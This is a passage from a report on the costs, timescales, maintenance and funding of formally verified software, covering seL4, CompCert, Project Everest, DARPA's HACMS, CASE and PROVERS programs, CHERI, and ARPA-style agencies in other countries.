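The original idea has an older precedent, though. The National Academies report that government standards helped drive early use of SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, in the 1990s. One of its first serious tests was SHOLIS, a system that helps naval crews operate helicopters safely at sea. The company that developed SPARK later used it for British air traffic control software with 250,000 lines of code, and the chipmaker Nvidia now uses it in firmware. Government demand did help build skills that civilian customers later paid for, but the air traffic system entered service in 2011, 18 years after work on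 SHOLIS began.

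## How proof timescales compare with program length

If verification takes a decade, it cannot fit into a program of three to five years. Whether it does take a decade depends on which work one counts, because four kinds of work run on separate clocks:

- **Tools:** building a proof assistant and the libraries that go with it.
- **Central proof:** showing that one system's code meets its specification.
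- **Extensions:** proving stronger properties, such as confidentiality, or carrying the proof down to the compiled program.
- **Maintenance:** repairing the proof when the code, the hardware or the tools change.

seL4 and CompCert, the two systems that persuaded DARPA to fund HACMS, have been through all four. Their developers also published how much labour the central proofs took.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

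According to Fisher and colleagues, the seL4 team spent 2 person-years designing and building the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and 9 more on tools and methods. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C and the proof about 480,000 lines. CompCert took about 3 person-years and has 42,000 lines of code and proof combined.

The labour figures for seL4 match those its developers gave in 2009. They had spent 2.2 person-years on the kernel, including a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and about 20 on the proof. Of those 20, 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into work specific to seL4. Published totals of 11, 13, 20 and 22 person-years therefore all describe the same project. The total of 13 covers the kernel and the seL4-specific proof work but not the general tools and libraries, and 22 covers everything.

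The line counts are harder to reconcile. In 2009 the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and the whole proof had 200,000. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later counted more than 600,000 in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, because the team had added security proofs and support for more hardware. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* now gives a figure of nearly 1 million.

The 480,000 lines must therefore include work done after 2009, but Fisher and colleagues list them beside the labour figure from 2009. Dividing 480,000 lines by 13 person-years gives about 37,000 lines per person-year, whereas the 2009 figures of 200,000 lines and 20 person-years give 10,000. A program manager who planned from the mismatched figures would expect a team to work almost four times as fast as the seL4 team did.

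CompCert's totals differ because the compiler kept growing. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes a version that produced code only for PowerPC processors. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* reports about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years as of 2018. All these figures work out to between 12,500 and 17,000 lines per person-year, so they are consistent.

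CompCert still took far less labour than seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is because a compiler's specification is much shorter than a kernel's and because a compiler works in separate passes. CompCert has more than ten passes, and its developers could prove each one independently.

### Six smaller proofs

Fisher and colleagues compare eight verified systems, using figures from the papers that introduced them.

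| System | What it is | Lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Microkernel | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 |
| CompCert | C compiler | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 |
| FSCQ | File system | 24,000 of code and proof | Under 5 |
| CertiKOS | Hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one computer | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 |
| RockSalt | Checker for untrusted code in a browser | 100 of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 |
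| Nucleus | Garbage collector, which frees unused memory | 6,000 of code and proof | 0.75 |
| Quark | Web browser | 5,500 of code and proof | 0.5 |
| SHA-256 and HMAC | Cryptographic functions | 407 of code, 14,400 of proof | Not given |

Apart from seL4, every system with a known figure took less than 5 person-years, so one expert could have completed any of them within a five-year program. But all except seL4 and CompCert were research prototypes, and many of the systems lacked features users would expect. Fisher and colleagues think seL4 may have taken so much effort partly because it is so robust. Adding the missing features to a prototype would mean more code to verify, so a product would probably take more effort than the smaller figures.

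### Five people and 54 months

If the work divides perfectly, five people can do 11 person-years of work in 2.2 years and 20 person-years in four years. Both would fit into HACMS's 54 months. Designing and building the kernel as well brings the total to 22 person-years, which would take five people about 53 months and leave about one month for demonstrations and attack tests.

The microkernel proof took about as long as one DARPA program, although nobody had completed such a proof for a system of similar size or complexity before. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) dates the design and central proof from April 2005 to July 2009, which is 51 months. The work took 22 person-years, an average of about five people over that period. Counting from November 2004, when a pilot project was already running, gives 56 months.

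The seL4 proof would have fitted less well into HACMS's 18-month phases. At the first deadline, in October 2006, the team was still proving that an early design, which lacked interrupts, matched an abstract specification. A manager holding a go/no-go review then would have had no finished proof to judge. In a last phase that began around November 2007, the team extended that proof to the full kernel and proved that the C code matched the design.

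The manager could have looked at the errors the proof was exposing. Work on the design led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them because of bugs. Testing and student projects then found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. An unfinished proof can therefore improve a system, but the number of errors found doesn't measure how much of the proof remains.

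The seL4 team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take only 8 person-years, including 6 for the proof, now that the tools were built. Five people could do that in about 19 months. This was only a forecast, but it suggests that a program could be much shorter if it starts after someone else has built the tools.

### Why proofs do not divide perfectly

The calculation for five people assumes that anyone can work on any part at any time. But some parts of a proof have to wait for others. For example, a team can't prove that code matches a design before it has the design.

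The published figures don't separate sequential work from the rest, but suppose that 2 of the 11 person-years are work that one person must finish before anyone else can start. Five people would then need 2 + 9/5 = 3.8 years instead of 2.2. Ten people would need 2.9 years, and no team could finish in less than two. If the total is 20 person-years, five people would need 5.6 years, which is longer than HACMS. The seL4 records show how long a team averaging five people took, but not whether ten could have done it in half the time.

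Invariants are another obstacle to dividing the work. The seL4 team proved more than 150 of them, and most depended on one another. For example, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching all of memory would be too slow, so the kernel makes one quick check in a tree that records which capabilities came from which. This check is sufficient only because several invariants hold, including that every object in use has a capability somewhere and that capabilities covering the same memory are related in the tree. Someone working on deletion therefore depends on facts that colleagues are still proving.

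Invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the proof about the design. Late in the project, the team added a new kind of capability that lets a program reply to a message once. The change affected less than 5 percent of the code, but it broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about one person-year.

How much the parts of a proof depend on each other varies between systems. CompCert's separate passes would let several people work in parallel, and a set of cryptographic functions is even easier to divide. For a program manager, a system's structure may therefore matter as much as its length.

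Program length still matters because proof effort seems to grow faster than the system does. Klein and colleagues analysed the seL4 records and found that the labour for a proof rose in proportion to its number of lines. That number rose roughly with the square of the number of definitions used in the statement being proved. If the same pattern holds for whole systems, doubling the length of the specification would quadruple the work, from seL4's 11 person-years to 44, which would take five people almost nine years. With a specification 43 percent longer than seL4's, the same five people would need 54 months, the full length of a program like HACMS.

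This is a rough guide at best. The analysis measured statements in one case and whole proofs in another, and the authors say they don't yet have a model that predicts cost. In a public archive of about 200 proof developments, the squared relationship was strong in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among them. All the labour figures date from before AI could write much of a proof.

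### Tools before the proof and extensions after it

The seL4 team spent 9 person-years on tools, which would take five people less than two years, so this part of the tool-building could fit into a program. This work included a precise mathematical model of C and of computer memory. The team also developed a method for testing kernel features in hours or days instead of weeks or months. Trustworthy Systems' *The L4.verified project* states that the team could not have developed a new high-assurance kernel in the available time without this method.

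The seL4 proof relied on the proof assistant Isabelle, which researchers started building in 1986. CompCert relied on Coq, which dates from 1984. Both proof assistants were about 20 years old when the main work on seL4 and CompCert began. No DARPA program lasts long enough to take a proof assistant from its first version to a proof of this size.

The extensions to seL4 also took years. The team published a proof of integrity in 2011 and one of confidentiality in 2013. It also proved that the compiled binary behaves as the C code does, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The 2014 article that brought these results together appeared nine years and three months after the pilot. The claim that verification takes a decade is therefore about right for a kernel with strong security proofs, but it overstates the time for the central proof by a factor of two.

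*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* reports that the confidentiality proof alone took 21 months and about 41 person-months. Almost half of that effort went into changing the specification and repairing the existing proof. The old specification sometimes let the kernel choose between several outcomes, and a choice that depended on a secret could reveal that secret. The team had to remove these choices before it could prove confidentiality.

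The central proof greatly reduced the work needed for the extension. Because the code provably matched the specification, the team could prove confidentiality for the specification and transfer the result to the code. The team estimated that a direct proof about the code would have taken at least 20 person-years. A later program could therefore take on this extension, but only if it had the earlier proof and people who understood it.

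A verified kernel needs maintenance, and someone to pay for it, for as long as people use the kernel. When the seL4 team first analysed how quickly their kernel responds to interrupts, they could guarantee a response only within about one second, which is far too slow for flight control. They redesigned the scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next. The redesign affected almost every part of the kernel that interacts with the scheduler, and re-verifying it took 9 person-months.

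The benefits of a proof also appear slowly. The seL4 project's website reports no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Unverified versions, including one for multicore processors, have had defects over the same period. The developers are reporting on their own product, but anyone can inspect its source code. A program manager who left in 2009 would have seen the cost of the proof but almost none of this record.

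The timeline shows how the four clocks overlap.

| Date | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Work on Coq begins | Tools |
| 1986 | Work on Isabelle begins | Tools |
| November 2004 | seL4 pilot under way | Central proof |
| 2005 | Main seL4 project begins in April. CompCert officially starts and has its first release | Central proof |
| July 2009 | seL4 team completes the functional correctness proof | Central proof |
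| 2011 | seL4 team publishes the integrity proof | Extensions |
| 2013 | seL4 team publishes the confidentiality proof | Extensions |
| February 2014 | Article on seL4 covers the security and binary proofs | Extensions |
| 2016 | Microsoft starts Project Everest | Tools and central proof |
| 2017 | CompCert is on sale, but work to qualify it for aviation continues | Maintenance and use |
| 2021 | Project Everest's team begins to move on | Maintenance and use |
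| 2026 | seL4 proofs for multicore processors and timing channels remain unfinished | Extensions |

Aviation certification slowed the CompCert compiler's adoption by industry, which took longer than its central proof. According to Wikipedia's *CompCert*, INRIA and the French research agency ANR funded the project, and the compiler now produces code for ARM, RISC-V and x86 processors as well as PowerPC.

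### Project Everest

Microsoft's Project Everest tried to build tools and complete large proofs on the same five-year schedule. It began in 2016 under a Microsoft Research scheme that funded ambitious projects for three to five years. The project aimed to write verified replacements for the software that protects web traffic, including cryptography, certificate handling, and TLS, the protocol browsers and servers use to set up a secure connection.

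Twenty-five researchers and engineers had expressed interest in joining, 21 of them at Microsoft. The project resembled a DARPA program in its length and ambition, but the researchers themselves proposed and ran it. Many of them also worked for a company that could use the results.

Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues reviewed the results nearly a decade later in *Project Everest* (2026). They took part in the project, so their judgment of its successes is not independent, but they are open about what they failed to finish.

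The cryptographic code was the first major success. Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel all use parts of it. The team also built EverParse, which generates verified parsers, the code that reads incoming data. Since 2021, parsers from EverParse have checked the outer headers of every message on the virtual network of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Ahman and colleagues say that this code has run for five years without incident.

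The team never attempted HTTPS, the top layer of the original plan. It also did not finish the proof of the TLS handshake, in which two computers agree on secret keys. The researchers wrote a detailed security proof on paper but did not connect it to their code. The handshake proof required expertise in the protocol standard, low-level programming, the verification language and cryptography, and nobody on the team had all four. The pandemic ended the meetings that had brought the team together every six months. In 2020 the developers of the verification language turned to getting EverParse into Windows.

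A later project, Bert13, used Everest's tools and the paper proof to complete a security proof for a new implementation of TLS 1.3. The proof combines results from several tools and does not yet give a single theorem about the whole protocol. The handshake proof therefore took longer than Everest's five years, but Everest left enough behind for others to finish it.

Everest's tools were less mature than Isabelle had been when the seL4 project began. The team chose F★, a verification language from 2011 that its developers had completely redesigned in 2015. Improving it took a large share of the project's resources. One researcher needed more than six months to verify a library for doubly linked lists, a standard textbook data structure, because F★ had poor support for reasoning about pointers.

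By 2020 the team had built a better system for such proofs, called Steel. But it had already written so much code in the older part of the language that converting it all would have taken too much labour. The cryptographic library still uses the older part. So a team that builds its tools and its proofs together risks getting the best tools after most of the proofs are done.

Automation can shorten the central proof while adding maintenance work, as it did in Everest. Everest's cryptographic library needed about two lines of proof for each line of code, compared with about 19 for seL4 in 2009. This comparison somewhat overstates F★'s advantage, because cryptographic functions depend on each other less than the parts of a kernel do, and the team generated many versions of a function from one proof. Solvers also made some proofs so fragile that renaming a variable could make them fail. The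 team kept a 2019 version of its solver until 2024, partly to avoid breaking old proofs.

### Do deadlines make proofs better?

Some of this evidence supports the opposite view, that a fixed end date is good for verification. A deadline gives a team a reason to prove fewer things and to build reusable tools. If effort does grow with the square of the specification's size, halving a specification that takes 11 person-years to prove would reduce the work to less than 3.

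The seL4 project gives this view some support. Its proof engineers asked the kernel's designers to rearrange code that was hard to verify, and the developers considered this essential to finishing in the time they had. The prototyping method also saved time. But a team with no deadline might have made the same choices just to reduce tedious work.

Everest provides more direct evidence, because its researchers worked with product teams that had release dates. Microsoft's engineers needed parsers that never read any part of the input twice, since an attacker could change the data between reads. The researchers had to prove this quickly to meet the product's schedule. The result was useful well beyond that product, and any Windows developer can now generate verified parsers during an ordinary build.

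The team had built and verified a layer that automatically picks the fastest version of each function for the user's processor. Outside adopters have not asked for this layer, because most already had their own. They wanted individual functions to copy into their own software. Earlier contact with these users might have shown the team which features to leave out and saved it some proofs.

The handshake faced the same pressure. Microsoft used Everest's handshake code in early versions of a new networking product, although the code's proof was incomplete and the code relied on an unverified way of managing memory. Microsoft switched to its standard Windows implementation of TLS once that supported the new protocol, so the handshake lost its most obvious user before anyone had finished the proof.

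Everest is one project, and it had no comparison team working without product deadlines. Still, the components that met their deadlines mostly had clear specifications and waiting users, while the proof that needed the most kinds of expertise fell behind schedule. A program manager who sets frequent deadlines should expect the same pattern, and may have to protect time for a difficult central proof.

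Cutting the specification can also create more work later than it saves. If the seL4 team had proved only that its kernel was free of memory errors, it would probably have finished sooner, and the result might have satisfied a milestone in 2009. But the later confidentiality proof relied on the full specification. Without it, the team would have had to prove confidentiality directly about the code, which would have taken 20 person-years or more instead of about three and a half.

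## Keeping proofs alive through successive programs

A machine-checked proof depends on a particular version of the code, a specification, a model of the hardware and a version of the proof assistant. While all four stay the same, the proof remains valid and needs no maintenance. But software in use rarely stays the same. Suppose a company builds drones on a verified kernel, and the program that paid for the proof then ends. Two years later the company moves to a newer processor, and an engineer changes 50 lines of the kernel to suit it. The proof assistant rejects the first step that relied on one of those lines, and the results that build on that step are no longer proved.

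The company can go back to the old processor, pay to repair the proof, or ship the new version without one, which is tempting because an unverified kernel runs just as well. By then the people who wrote the proof have other jobs, and their replacements would have to learn hundreds of thousands of lines of it. The repair also grows with every further change to the code.

### What it takes to keep seL4 verified

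seL4 has largely escaped this because its developers never stopped working on its proofs. The seL4 Foundation, a membership body that looks after the kernel, dates this continual work back to 2009. Most changes to the kernel come from new features, simpler interfaces and faster code. Bug fixes, a frequent reason for changing ordinary software, hardly arise in the verified code. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Engineering* adds two causes from outside the kernel: new hardware platforms and new releases of Isabelle.

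The table combines figures from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*.

| Year | Lines of proof | What the proofs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 200,000 | Functional correctness on one type of processor |
| 2015 | About 500,000 | Security properties and the compiled program as well |
| 2022 | More than 1 million | Three types of processor, with work starting on a fourth |
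| 2026 | Well over 1 million | Most properties on the fourth type, 64-bit Arm |

Between 2009 and 2022 the proofs grew by at least 800,000 lines, or about 62,000 a year. At the original team's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year, the growth alone would have occupied six people full-time. The work may have needed fewer people, because tools have improved and a proof for a new processor can reuse much of an old one. But the estimate doesn't count rewritten lines, which took work without adding to the total.

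Andronick (2019), in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target*, points out that seL4 has several proofs, each covering particular properties on particular processors with particular features. A buyer who hears that seL4 is verified therefore has to ask which version. In 2018, for example, its developers described a version that limits how much processor time each task can use, which matters in vehicles that run critical and less critical software on one computer. Heiser expects the verification of that version to finish in 2027.

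One of seL4's results did go out of date. Researchers had calculated the longest time the kernel could take to respond on Armv6 processors, which are now mostly obsolete. Arm then stopped publishing how long each instruction takes, so the researchers could not repeat the calculation for its newer chips, and no proof engineer could have supplied the missing information. Heiser's group recently redid the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors instead.

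The method for proving that the compiled kernel matches its C code, which its creators published in 2013, also needed new people to continue the work. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, Nick Spinale and colleagues at another company are now doing so with money from the foundation.

Such repairs are hard to budget for. The seL4 Foundation calls predicting their cost "a bit of a black art", and anyone who wants a verified feature that is not already planned has to fund it.

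### From HACMS to CASE

DARPA's programs rarely pay to maintain a finished result. Researchers get around this by joining a new program that builds on the old one and repairing the old proofs because the new work depends on them.

After HACMS ended in April 2017, its air team's leaders went on to Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, or CASE. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025*, "the same team" led both. HACMS had mostly strengthened existing vehicles, whereas CASE tried to design systems to resist attack from the start.

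CASE also worked to close a gap in the HACMS proofs, which had covered a model of the start-up program but not its code. CASE included a framework for verified initialisation and configuration, and by 2022 Andronick listed initialisation among seL4's proved properties.

Kansas State University, which was not a HACMS performer, brought in HAMR, a tool it had developed with Galois. Engineers model a system's components and connections, and HAMR generates the code that links the components and configures seL4 to keep them apart. Engineers then write only the application code inside each component.

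The third program in the chain is Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems, or PROVERS. The organisations that recur are easy to trace.

| Performer | HACMS | CASE | PROVERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace (formerly Rockwell Collins) | System-level proofs | Team leader | Team leader |
| The seL4 group | Kernel and component platform | Verified start-up and configuration | Kernel proofs at Proofcraft, operating system at UNSW Sydney |
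| Kansas State University | Not involved | HAMR | HAMR, extended to newer languages |

The individuals changed more than the organisations did. The publication list in *Proof Engineering* includes a main paper from HACMS and one from CASE, each with 12 authors. Only Darren Cofer of Collins and Gerwin Klein of the seL4 group are on both. Eight of the CASE authors later appeared on the team chart for PROVERS, compared with four of the HACMS authors. Author lists leave out many engineers, but these suggest that few people continued from HACMS to CASE, while many continued from CASE to PROVERS.

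The funding had gaps too. Nearly seven years passed between the final HACMS demonstration and the start of research under PROVERS in March 2024, and CASE covered only part of that time. The main CASE paper appeared in March 2022. DARPA announced PROVERS in March 2023, almost a year before the research began.

Other customers paid for some of the work between DARPA programs. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports a contract to apply HACMS technology to US Navy programs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began studying seL4 in 2016 and later invested in it.

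### PROVERS makes proof repair a goal

DARPA's *Show Us the Proof* (2023) presents PROVERS as a successor to HACMS. Most HACMS techniques still required experts, and William Martin, the PROVERS program manager, wanted ordinary software developers and systems engineers to be able to use such techniques without much disruption to their work. Martin also ran a smaller project, PEARLS, which used machine learning to help write and maintain proofs.

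The program lasts 42 months in three phases. According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, the tools should guide engineers towards designs that are easy to verify and "reduce the proof repair workload". As in HACMS, a red team attacks the results. DARPA has also hired a separate federally funded research centre to evaluate them, whose measurements could provide the kind of figures HACMS lacked. DARPA doesn't mention a comparison group building the same systems without formal methods.

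Collins leads INSPECTA, the project of one of the PROVERS teams. Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* lists three consecutive stages, which start in March 2024 and end in March 2025, September 2026 and September 2027. Cofer (2024), under the same title, describes how the work is divided.

| Partner | Main task |
|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace | System models, and the mission computer for a small drone launched from a tube |
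| DornerWorks | An unrestricted drone platform that every partner can use |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Verification of components written in Rust, a memory-safe language |
| Kansas State University | HAMR |
| Proofcraft | seL4 proofs that survive change |
| UNSW Sydney | LionsOS, an operating system on top of seL4 |
| University of Kansas | Proof repair with machine learning, and automatic generation of components |

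The pairing of an open and a restricted platform comes straight from HACMS.

Proofcraft is trying to reduce the number of repairs in two ways. The first is to prove the kernel correct once for any hardware platform that meets certain conditions. One condition might be that the kernel's memory does not overlap the addresses of any device. A tool can then read the addresses for a new platform and check the condition, so nobody has to change the proof.

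The second is to separate the parts of the proof that depend on the type of processor from those that don't. Suppose half of a proof is independent of the processor. Separate proofs for four processors would repeat that half four times, and a change to it would need four repairs. If the proofs share that half, a change to it needs only one repair, and the total length falls from four proofs to two and a half.

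LionsOS relies on small components instead. If effort grows with the square of a specification's size, verifying 20 equally sized, fully independent components separately would take one-twentieth of the effort of verifying them as a single block. Heiser calls such estimates highly optimistic, because dividing a system adds interfaces that also need specifications. Dividing the system also helps with maintenance, because a change inside one component leaves the other 19 proofs intact as long as that component's interface stays the same.

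LionsOS components are small. The driver for one Ethernet controller, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same controller has 4,775. The plan for the second phase of INSPECTA included showing that engineers can replace a LionsOS component and verify the new one cheaply.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the INSPECTA team reported running Collins's RapidEdge drone software on seL4. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a simulated surveillance mission with several drones, in which a real circuit board ran the software and other computers simulated the aircraft. The software ran unmodified inside a virtual machine and produced the same flight behaviour as in an earlier flight demonstration.

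The team ran only part of the software on seL4, because RapidEdge needs several processor cores and seL4's support for multiple cores was still under development. It simulated two applications that did not fit on one core. It also used a development board, because Collins expected to change the flight hardware soon.

Boeing had taken almost the same step with its helicopter in the first phase of HACMS. The RapidEdge version has only one external interface, which gives a remote attacker fewer ways in. But the demonstration tested whether the software could still fly the mission, not how well it resisted attack. More than a decade after Boeing's work, Collins still had to start near the beginning of the same process for a new product, though it had better tools and did not have to change its own code.

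The 2026 results relate more closely to making proof work easier. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that turns written requirements into contracts, code and proofs. The team tried it on the control software for an infant incubator, a standard example from a US aviation handbook. An OpenAI coding model working alone ran for 33 minutes and used about 19 million input tokens (pieces of text) without finishing any contracts.

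The team then gave the assistant rules for writing contracts, extracted from examples that the verification tools accepted. The assistant used these rules to write over 40 contracts from 37 pages of requirements. In a second experiment, it took under 20 minutes to repair about 17 errors in the application code and get the code to pass all the verification checks.

The comparison is biased in favor of the rules, because the recorded run without them used an older version of the model than the run with them. The rules also came from the same incubator example they were tested on. The team's next test, on a DornerWorks system, should better show whether the method works elsewhere.

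Several results concern proofs and tools that other projects can use. Proofcraft has extended seL4's security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors. This required new techniques, because the virtual processors that seL4 gives to guest systems can leave data in physical registers when the kernel switches between programs. PROVERS also helped mature CN, a tool from Cambridge for verifying C code. Galois used CN to verify an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system, but had to replace the calls to seL4 with simplified stand-ins.

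Under its published schedule, INSPECTA was due to enter its last phase in September 2026. In July 2026 Cofer still saw barriers to using formal methods in defence and aerospace companies, according to CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026). Tahat and colleagues list the shortage of commercially supported tools as one of these barriers.

Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027, the year PROVERS ends, so a delay of a few months could leave it incomplete when DARPA's money runs out. Cyberagentur, a German government agency, also funds this work, and it funds the verification of the multicore version of seL4. Collins needs multiple cores to run RapidEdge in full, so the proofs for a DARPA demonstration depend partly on German money.

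### CHERI's DARPA contracts and British funding

CHERI, a processor design from Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, has had support from a longer and steadier series of DARPA programs. In an ordinary processor, a pointer is only a memory address. A CHERI pointer also records which region of memory a program may reach through it and what it may do there, and the processor checks these limits at every use. A program that tries to read past the end of an array then fails instead of leaking the data stored next to it.

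This protects existing C programs without requiring a proof about each one. The formal work concerns the instruction set, which defines precisely what each processor instruction does. The researchers have proved that complete instruction sets, detailed enough to boot an operating system, have the intended security properties. The proofs do not establish that a particular chip follows the definition.

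The University of Cambridge's *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI)* lists four DARPA programs that have supported the project since 2010: CRASH, MRC, SSITH and CPM. The acknowledgements in Moore (2025) and in Light Blue Touchpaper (2019), a Cambridge security blog, together list seven DARPA contracts. The contract years in the table come from the contract numbers.

| Start | Funder | Support |
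|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DARPA | Main contract under CRASH |
| 2011 | DARPA | Contract under MRC, a program on secure cloud computing |
| 2018 | DARPA | Two contracts from the period of SSITH, a program on secure hardware |
| 2019 | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Arm's experimental Morello processor, under Digital Security by Design |
| 2022 to 2024 | DARPA | Three further contracts |
| 2024 | UKRI and Britain's science and technology department | Chips and software for the market |
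| 2027 (planned) | UKRI | A centre to promote adoption, until March 2030 |

DARPA continued to fund CHERI between the contracts of 2011 and 2018, supporting its work with Arm from 2014 and its work on RISC-V processors from 2017. British support began before DARPA's had ended.

The British money has increasingly gone to adoption, which DARPA leaves to others. Light Blue Touchpaper values the programme behind Morello at £187 million. UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers* describes a further package, with almost £15 million for three companies to put CHERI into products and £6.1 million for supporting software. In July 2026 UKRI (2026) invited bids for the planned centre, which may cost up to £7.7 million over 39 months. UKRI would pay 80 percent of that and expects industrial partners to contribute too.

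CHERI also kept its leaders. Robert Watson, Simon Moore and Peter Sewell of Cambridge were principal investigators in 2019 and still are. Peter Neumann of SRI held the same role from 2010 until his death in May 2026. This continuity mattered because the project moved from MIPS processors to Arm and RISC-V, and each instruction set needed its own formal model.

The comparison with seL4 is imperfect because British ministers can present CHERI as a way to build a domestic chip industry, and few verified programs offer a government anything similar.

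### Foundations, non-profits and support companies

A proof doesn't have to depend on the next research program for funding. The seL4 Foundation collects money from its members and can spend it on projects that no single customer needs enough to buy, such as the new work on compiled code. That income is limited, and under the foundation's rules, anyone who wants a new feature outside its plans has to pay for it.

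The foundation may also be able to increase demand for proofs. Its chief executive, June Andronick, persuaded the drafters of a European cybersecurity standard for operating systems to include formal verification. The standard supports the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027. Under the earlier draft, the maker of a verified system would also have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have accepted all three of Andronick's additions, but the standard is not yet final. If the additions remain, companies selling in Europe will have a commercial reason to keep their proofs up to date.

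Shared tools need upkeep as much as proofs do. The Lean FRO, which develops the Lean proof assistant, is a focused research organisation, a non-profit team with one technical mission and a time limit. It started in July 2023 with a five-year mission, about the length of a long DARPA program. Unlike a DARPA program, it has had financial independence as a goal from the start, and it plans to become a permanent foundation like those behind Rust and Linux.

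The Lean FRO's money comes largely from donors. Lean FRO (2023) names the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin as early supporters. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* announced a later gift to both the Lean FRO and Lean's main library of mathematics. Donors can more easily support a tool with thousands of users than a proof about one company's drone. Maintaining Lean does not maintain the proofs written in it, which may need repairs when Lean changes.

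Companies that sell support fill that gap. Klein, Andronick and Rafal Kolanski left Trustworthy Systems to found Proofcraft, which sells verification work on seL4 and other systems. A customer can hire it to repair a proof long after a program has ended. But customers pay for the processors and features they use, so perhaps none will pay for a property that helps everyone a little. DARPA supports Proofcraft's work on longer-lasting proofs, which would benefit every later user.

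| Arrangement | Who pays | What it is best at maintaining | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of programs | A research agency | Proofs that the next program builds on | The next manager chooses another subject |
| Membership foundation | Users and supporters | Common code and proofs | Members contribute too little |
| Time-limited non-profit | Mostly donors | Shared tools | It ends before it can support itself |
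| Support company | Individual customers | The versions customers use | Nobody buys work of general benefit |

These arrangements draw on the same small group of experts. Andronick leads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation. Leonardo de Moura, who leads the Lean FRO, also works at Amazon. In October 2026, Ullrich (2026) announced a second job at &Truth, a new software verification company, while staying at the Lean FRO. Such overlaps spread knowledge and let experts earn a living, but a few resignations could weaken several of these organisations at once.

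### Is chaining a strength of the model?

The ARPA model makes chains of programs possible because a program manager can design a program around an earlier result and choose the people who produced it. CHERI's history suggests that such a chain can continue without the same manager supporting it throughout. Its DARPA money came from at least four programs in two offices over 14 years, so several officials must have independently thought it worth supporting.

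The move from HACMS to PROVERS seems to have depended more on individuals. Fisher, who had conceived HACMS, returned to DARPA to head the office that runs PROVERS, and Martin had already been working on proof maintenance. PROVERS might have started without either of them, but DARPA's rules did not require anyone to follow up HACMS.

Judging the method by the chains that survived also makes it look more reliable than it is. If each program had only an even chance of leading to a successor, one in four would still start a chain of three programs. The secure kernels of the 1970s had no such chain of successors.

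A chain of programs also preserves only what the next program needs. Each manager has to propose a new goal, because "keep the existing proofs working" is a weak answer to Heilmeier's question about what is new. PROVERS supports seL4's proofs because its demonstrations run on seL4. But PROVERS is also moving HAMR to a newer component framework than CAmkES, which HACMS used, so older work on CAmkES may lose its maintainers even though the chain continues.

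Chaining is therefore better seen as an opportunity that capable researchers have used well than as something the DARPA model provides. The seL4 and CHERI teams both became less dependent on chaining by finding support from other governments and from customers before DARPA's support ended.

A program could also set aside money to maintain its proofs after it ends. At the HACMS air team's average of $800,000 a year per organisation, keeping one organisation at work for two more years would have cost about $1.6 million, or 9 percent of the team's budget. That would have been enough time to train a successor or find a paying customer, but DARPA would have paid mainly to keep an old proof valid.

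## How other agencies copied the model

Governments have since built other agencies on DARPA's pattern, and a verification group whose DARPA money has run out could apply to one of them. Four tests show how closely each agency follows the pattern: whether it is independent of its parent department, can hire people and sign contracts freely, gives its managers real discretion, and has a customer for its results. Azoulay and colleagues include the first three in their definition of the ARPA model, but not the customer.

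| Agency | Independence | Hiring and contracts | Managers' discretion | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSARPA (US homeland security, 2002) | Weak, because department officials restricted it | Hired former DARPA managers | Restricted along with the agency | Border officers, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard |
| IARPA (US intelligence, 2006) | Answers to the Director of National Intelligence, not to one spy agency | Managers on fixed terms | Managers design and run programs | The intelligence agencies |
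| ARPA-E (US energy, 2009) | Reports directly to the Secretary of Energy | Exempt from civil-service hiring rules, with custom contracts | Wide, but reviewers score proposals | None of its own |
| SPRIND (Germany, 2019) | A state-owned company that gained more freedom from ministries in 2023 | Can pay more than the civil service | Juries choose the winners of its competitions | None of its own |
| ARPA-H (US health, 2022) | Formally inside the National Institutes of Health, but its director answers to the health secretary | Managers on fixed terms, with custom contracts | Managers design programs outside the institutes' usual peer review | None of its own |
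| ARIA (Britain, 2022) | A separate public body with one approved business case | High pay, and a choice of grants, loans, investments and prizes | Managers can overrule reviewers | None of its own |

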